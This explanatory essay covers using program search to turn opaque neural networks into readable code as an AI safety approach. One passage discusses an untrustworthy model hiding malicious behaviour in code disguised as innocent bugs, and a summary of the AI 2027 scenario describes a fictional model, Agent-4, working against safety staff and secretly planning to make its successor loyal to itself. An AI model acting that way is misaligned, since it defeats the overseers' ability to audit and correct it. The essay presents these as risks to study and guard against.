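A language model's skill at one narrow step, such as picking the date out of an email, can move into code in a similar way. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) records the model's inputs and answers at that step, and the program search uses them as test cases. A coding model writes Python functions, the system tests them, and the failures go back to the coding model for another round. The chosen function can decline to answer, and the language model then handles that case.

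*Program Distillation* uses the word "distillation" more loosely. The language model writes the program's code but never demonstrates how to play. The evaluator uses the game's score, so it rewards good play whether or not the model would play that way.

A more direct way to copy a network would be to read its weights. Goworek and colleagues gave two models the weights of a small network that plays Breakout and asked for equivalent Python, without letting them run the network. Both wrote programs that matched the network's move in all 49,189 situations tested. But GPT-6 Astra had written that network by hand, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, so it was close to being a program already. When given networks that the researchers had trained on three new games, Astra could work out where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

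### One solution, and the ability to write the next

In the same study, Goworek and colleagues invented mirrored and upside-down variants of Breakout, so that no model could have seen them in training. The network that Astra had written for the ordinary game scored 0.5 on one variant and 0 on the other. When they gave Astra the variants, it wrote new networks that averaged 515 on both, about as well as on the original. A Python program with the same strategy would presumably fail on the variants too, because it contains a solution to only one game. The ability to write solutions for new games is still in Astra's weights.

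Some found programs are more general than this. AlphaEvolve's rule for Kakeya sets works for infinitely many primes, and a planner that learns how squares behave should work on other boards of the same kind. But neither can write a program for a different kind of problem.

In most systems, program search leaves the language model's weights unchanged and extracts one solution at a time. Distilling a network trained for a single game is different, because a perfect copy would contain everything useful the network could do. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 produced the best set of 27 programs under standard settings, with an average score of 0.728, compared with 0.656 for networks trained with PPO. All 27 programs run on an ordinary desktop processor without calling a model, but producing a program for another task would require a language model again.

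## Could AI systems use program search to replace neural networks with readable software?

A program search solves one task at a time, but a strong enough language model could run many searches until ordinary software did much of what neural networks do now. This interests AI safety researchers because, in Amodei's view, many of the risks of AI come from opacity. People can't predict from a network's weights whether it will do something harmful that its developers didn't intend, so nobody can rule out such behaviour, and it is also hard to find firm evidence that the danger is real.

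The argument for rebuilding networks as software has four steps, and the evidence gets weaker from each step to the next.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Strong neural models write good code. | Strong. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and Codex wrote players for dozens of Atari games without human help. |
| People can inspect code. | Mixed. Herrmann and Pallez reduced one of FunSearch's packing programs to a sentence, but could not understand the other from its few lines. |
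| So these models can rebuild, task by task, what networks do now. | Partial. Code has matched trained networks at inlining and at some control and prediction tasks. It does far worse on photographs and open-ended questions. |
| The field could then do without opaque systems. | None. Each new task still needs a language model, because the general skill stays in its weights. |

### Needing networks only for learning

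Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that neural networks are needed for learning, but not for using what has been learned. Training works because a tiny change to a weight changes the output only slightly, so a computer can calculate which way to adjust every weight at once. Code cannot be adjusted this way, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Once training ends, however, a network is only one of many ways to organise a large calculation.

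Their plan is for AI systems to discover the knowledge and then move it into ordinary software, with a mathematical proof that the software meets a specification that people would control. An AI could write the software and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. Such a checker can be small. One for a large library of mathematics is 300 lines of Python.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that no AI could yet verify code on its own, but by 2026 teams of agents were writing quantum programs with proofs that Lean accepted. There is less support for Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that the software would perform as well as the network. They note that older methods beat networks at estimating values between known points when there are only a few inputs. But a small photograph has 3,072 inputs, and code does badly on such images. A network is already a program, so what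 matters is whether a much shorter program can do the same job in a way that a person can follow.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to get from a network to code. A language model could write out what it has learned as code, much as a physicist turns a feel for falling objects into an equation. Humans are the only species that does this well, so they worry that an AI might need human-level intelligence to do it, and that such an AI could arrive too late to help make AI safe. Alternatively, a separate AI system could read the trained network's weights and extract the algorithm.

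Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried the second approach on small recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS, converts the numbers in a network's memory into whole numbers, works out how each input changes them, and searches for a formula that makes the same changes. If a network has learned to report whether it has seen an odd number of 1s, its memory needs only two states, so the extracted program could be one line: `state = (state + bit) % 2`.

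MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks and GPT-4 solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43. Newer language models would surely do better than GPT-4, but MIPS doesn't need human-written code to learn from. MIPS may be hard to extend, though. According to a summary by IAIFI, the research institute where Tegmark works, transformers are vastly more complex and their internal states don't form such neat clusters. In 2026, Goworek and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks trained on new games, and it still mostly missed how the games worked.

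### Trusting a program without trusting its author

A 2023 forum post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, compares readable programs to mathematical proofs, which anyone with the training can check without trusting the mathematician who wrote them. Trusting a chess move requires either trusting the player or being good at chess. But if an opaque model wrote a readable chess program, people could check the program and then trust its moves. The post applies the same idea to medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they can't test its answer to every possible question. If the model instead wrote explicit rules for giving advice, developers might be able to confirm that no input leads to a recommendation of homeopathy.

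According to a reply to the post, an interpretability researcher has to explain a particular network, while someone rebuilding it can write any program that does the task about as well, provided they can explain that program. A fully explained network would itself be such a program, so rebuilding can't be harder than interpretability. It may be much easier, because the person rebuilding can choose a design that is simple to explain. For instance, a chess program that combines an ordinary search algorithm with a small network is easier to explain than one large network that chooses every move.

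This logic is sound, but both tasks could still be impossible. If no readable program can do a chief executive's job, nobody will fully explain a network that does it either, as the 2023 forum post's author accepts. The reply's author doubts that anyone will ever fully explain the strongest chess networks, because someone who keeps asking why a network values some feature of a position will eventually be told that it works on average. The post's author answers that people give each other advice like this all the time, such as starting a maze from the end, and counts such a rule as interpretable if people can understand it, even without a deeper justification.

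### The cost of maintaining expert systems

People tried to write expertise as rules long before language models existed. An expert system applies if-then rules that its builders collected from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify blood infections and recommend antibiotics. In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and the company had to keep updating them as its products changed. Many companies bought expert systems in the 1980s, but the market collapsed towards the end of the decade.

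In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng argues that rule systems of this kind were often powerful enough but took too much work to maintain. An engineer adds a rule to fix one case and breaks another, so someone adds another rule, and soon nobody dares delete any of them. Weng compares this to spinning thread by hand, which one person can do but which becomes unmanageable at scale. Coding agents could make large rule systems manageable, as spinning machines did for thread production, because they can rerun the old tests after every change and record what failed. In the Atari experiments, Weng told the agents to simplify the code after every new best score and check that the score hadn't dropped.

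The 2023 forum post makes a similar point about Watson, IBM's question-answering system. A large team of experts spent four years building Watson. The post estimates that someone could get similar performance in an afternoon by further training GPT-2, an early language model. But in the post's hypothetical scenario, a fleet of AI engineers puts 1,000 years of work into a readable system over a weekend. At human speed, that would take about 180,000 engineers working in parallel around the clock.

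Segerie and Gédéon (2024) propose a way to do this in *Constructability*. A language model would start from a plainly coded AI system and propose changes to it. People would review each change with the help of automatic checks before accepting it, as programmers already do with one another's work. They cite the chess program Stockfish as one precedent. Before 2020, when it used no deep learning, Stockfish gained more than 700 Elo points while its code stayed about the same length. A player rated 700 points above an opponent can expect about 98% of the points in a match. A rule-based program can therefore become superhuman without its code growing much longer, at least in a game where a computer can test every change. But Stockfish became a hybrid in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

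Their own experiment was less successful. They tried to recognise the flowers in one ImageNet category by training tiny neural networks to detect parts such as petals and then combining the results. The combined system scored 76% on a test where guessing would score 50% and an ordinary trained network scored 92%, and its parts were still neural networks.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a different explanation for why hand-built knowledge does worse in the long run in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a general method that uses more computation overtakes it. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. Go followed the same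 pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write in by hand, and that researchers should build in only the general methods, search and learning, that can discover them.

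Program search relies on search rather than rules written by hand. Segerie and Gédéon make a similar reply to Sutton, arguing that his lesson requires computation and search but not deep learning. This answers only part of the objection, because Sutton also wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered." A program found this way contains a discovery, but making the next one still requires the language model and the search.

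Some recent results fit Sutton's pattern. In Weng's Atari tests, code was well ahead of PPO's networks after a million steps but slightly behind after ten million. LeaPR's chess programs gained almost nothing from more data, while a neural network kept improving. These results might reflect the weaknesses of current search methods rather than a permanent limit on code.

A readable learning algorithm might not solve the problem either. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) questions the dream of making AI safe by writing a beautiful, carefully commented algorithm for intelligence. The code that trains a neural network can already be short and clear, but what the network learns is opaque. Any other learning algorithm would also have to store what it learned somewhere.

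### Rule systems that outgrow their readers

Weng accepts that a rule system can grow until even a coding agent can't maintain it. *Learning Beyond Gradients* uses the term "coupling complexity" for the number of interdependent rules, tests and past fixes that an editor has to consider to make one change. A 500-line program with clearly separated parts may be easier to maintain than an 80-line one in which every line affects every other. Weng expects better models, better tests and cleaner design to raise the limit on what an agent can maintain, but only if the agent regularly condenses old patches into simpler rules. These are working hypotheses, and Weng has not measured the limit.

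Even if an agent can maintain a huge program, people may not be able to understand it. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, that comes to 100 million lines, about the size of Apple's macOS. They argue from this that a great deal of human knowledge could fit into a program as large as those companies already manage. But reading that much code at one line a second would take more than three years without a break.

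Another reply to the 2023 forum post raises the related worry that a pile of special-purpose rules might still fail more often than a model trained from scratch, because interesting tasks have many edge cases. Readable rules would let people understand a failure only after it happens. The reply's two examples are judging whether a text is positive or negative and rewording a sentence, where rules would have to cover a very wide range of inputs.

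### Work that nobody can score

A program search also needs an evaluator for each task it takes over. A compiler rule can be judged by the size of the software it produces, and a Breakout program by its score. A chief executive's decision is harder to judge because its results may take years to appear, and nobody can rerun those years with a different decision. Proofs have the same limitation because someone has to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro think it would be quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but they give "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example of a requirement that is hard to specify.

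Some research problems suit automated search better than others. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that beat human researchers at a well-specified problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They hope such agents will free people for the vaguer, riskier projects that most need human judgement. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that searching for better interpretability methods would require a score that compares very different methods fairly. A search for readable replacements would also need a score for readability, and simple measures such as length are a poor guide to it.

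For some tasks that nobody can score directly, including matters of taste, a search could reward programs for giving the same answers as the existing network, as distillation does. But the resulting program would inherit the network's mistakes, and a better program could lose points for correcting them.

### Readable code with an opaque maintainer

Weng's Breakout player runs without a neural network, but Weng regards the player as only one part of a larger system that includes tests, records and a coding agent that keeps improving it. If the game changed, someone would probably have to run the agent again. Code for a robot in a busy kitchen would need changes much more often. People could in principle make those changes themselves because the code is readable, but Weng argues for using agents because maintaining such systems would be too much work for people. The larger a rule system becomes,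 then, the harder it would be to manage without the agent.

Some systems that use readable code still need a language model to interpret it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents game players' strategies as source code so that each player can respond to the other's strategy, which is impractical when the strategy is millions of weights. In theory, this allows cooperation that would otherwise be hard to sustain. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, but a program could check that its opponent will cooperate before cooperating itself. A language model interprets the opponent's code and writes the response, so a person can read both strategies, but an opaque model still does the adapting.

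An untrustworthy model could also hide malicious behaviour in its code. A comment on *Constructability* cites the Underhanded C Contest as evidence that programmers can often disguise such code as innocent mistakes. Guarding against every such trick would mean guarding against every bug. Segerie and Gédéon would confine the coding model to the lab, have other models help people audit its code, and test the code as heavily as the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. They also want an international agreement to keep powerful models inside the labs, but concede that the world doesn't seem to be moving in that direction.

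They speculate that a language model might one day write a plain-code system more capable than itself, which would end the field's dependence on deep learning. Claude's weak attempts to write a language model by hand for Ok and Lee suggest that this is still a long way off.

### Searches that make neural networks cheaper

Much of the program search in use today improves neural networks. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to write programs, made a matrix kernel 23% faster and so cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips, and that it is making rapid progress on the building blocks of neural networks. The advertising company WPP used it to refine parts of its AI models and got 10% better accuracy than its engineers had achieved by hand. Each such improvement means that a readable replacement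 has to compete with a better or more efficient network.

Weng's proposal for combining code and networks would also improve the networks. Code would respond quickly to new experience and turn it into clean, tested data, which developers would periodically use to update a neural network.

Automated researchers are also making networks safer without replacing them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score on ten kinds of failure. For deception in one small model, it closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced researchers. Results like these weaken the case for a costly switch to readable code, although a network that behaves better on tests is still opaque. Google's choice of a formula for its data centres also showed some commercial demand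 for readable code.

### Asking an AI to design a more transparent successor

Some safety researchers would use advanced AI to look for alternatives to neural networks. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, discusses several ways to make AI more transparent. Developers can have opaque models write out their reasoning, or they can study the models' internal workings. More radically, they could replace machine learning with a new paradigm, for example by trying to "make AI good-old-fashioned again." People who code a system themselves already understand how it works, so they don't need to reverse-engineer it. Program search would provide only part of that benefit, because people would still have to work out what the AI-written code does.

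Carlsmith acknowledges the objection that no alternative comes close to machine learning. He answers that developers could use machine learning until AI reaches roughly human level, then have those systems search for a more transparent design before anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He still considers this by far the most speculative approach, and it offers little guidance on what to build now. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) nevertheless argues for trying extremely hard to automate safety research, even though it could fail in many ways, because making superintelligence safe may take a great deal of work in a short time.

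AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, illustrates how competition could discourage a company from switching to a more transparent system. Safety staff at a fictional company, OpenBrain, suspect that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. They want to stop using it and have the older Agent-3 design a transparent and trustworthy system, "even if less capable." The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 also secretly plans to make the next model loyal to itself, which illustrates a danger of letting an opaque model design its successor.

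*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which the AI company OpenBrain slows down and first builds Safer-1, a model that its staff don't fully trust but can monitor because it reasons in English. AIs do all the coding and most of the intellectual work, while people read the reports, argue about them and try to find a safe way forward. Safer-1 is more transparent than the earlier model Agent-4, but it is still a neural network rather than ordinary code.

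Others doubt that safety work should be handed to AI. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) reports that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand it over once AI can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that humanity could otherwise be "left in the dust." But according to the article, the only available solution may not be a good one.

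Slower AI development would leave more time to try other designs. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. A company that gave up some capability for readable code would be at less of a disadvantage if its rivals also had to slow down.
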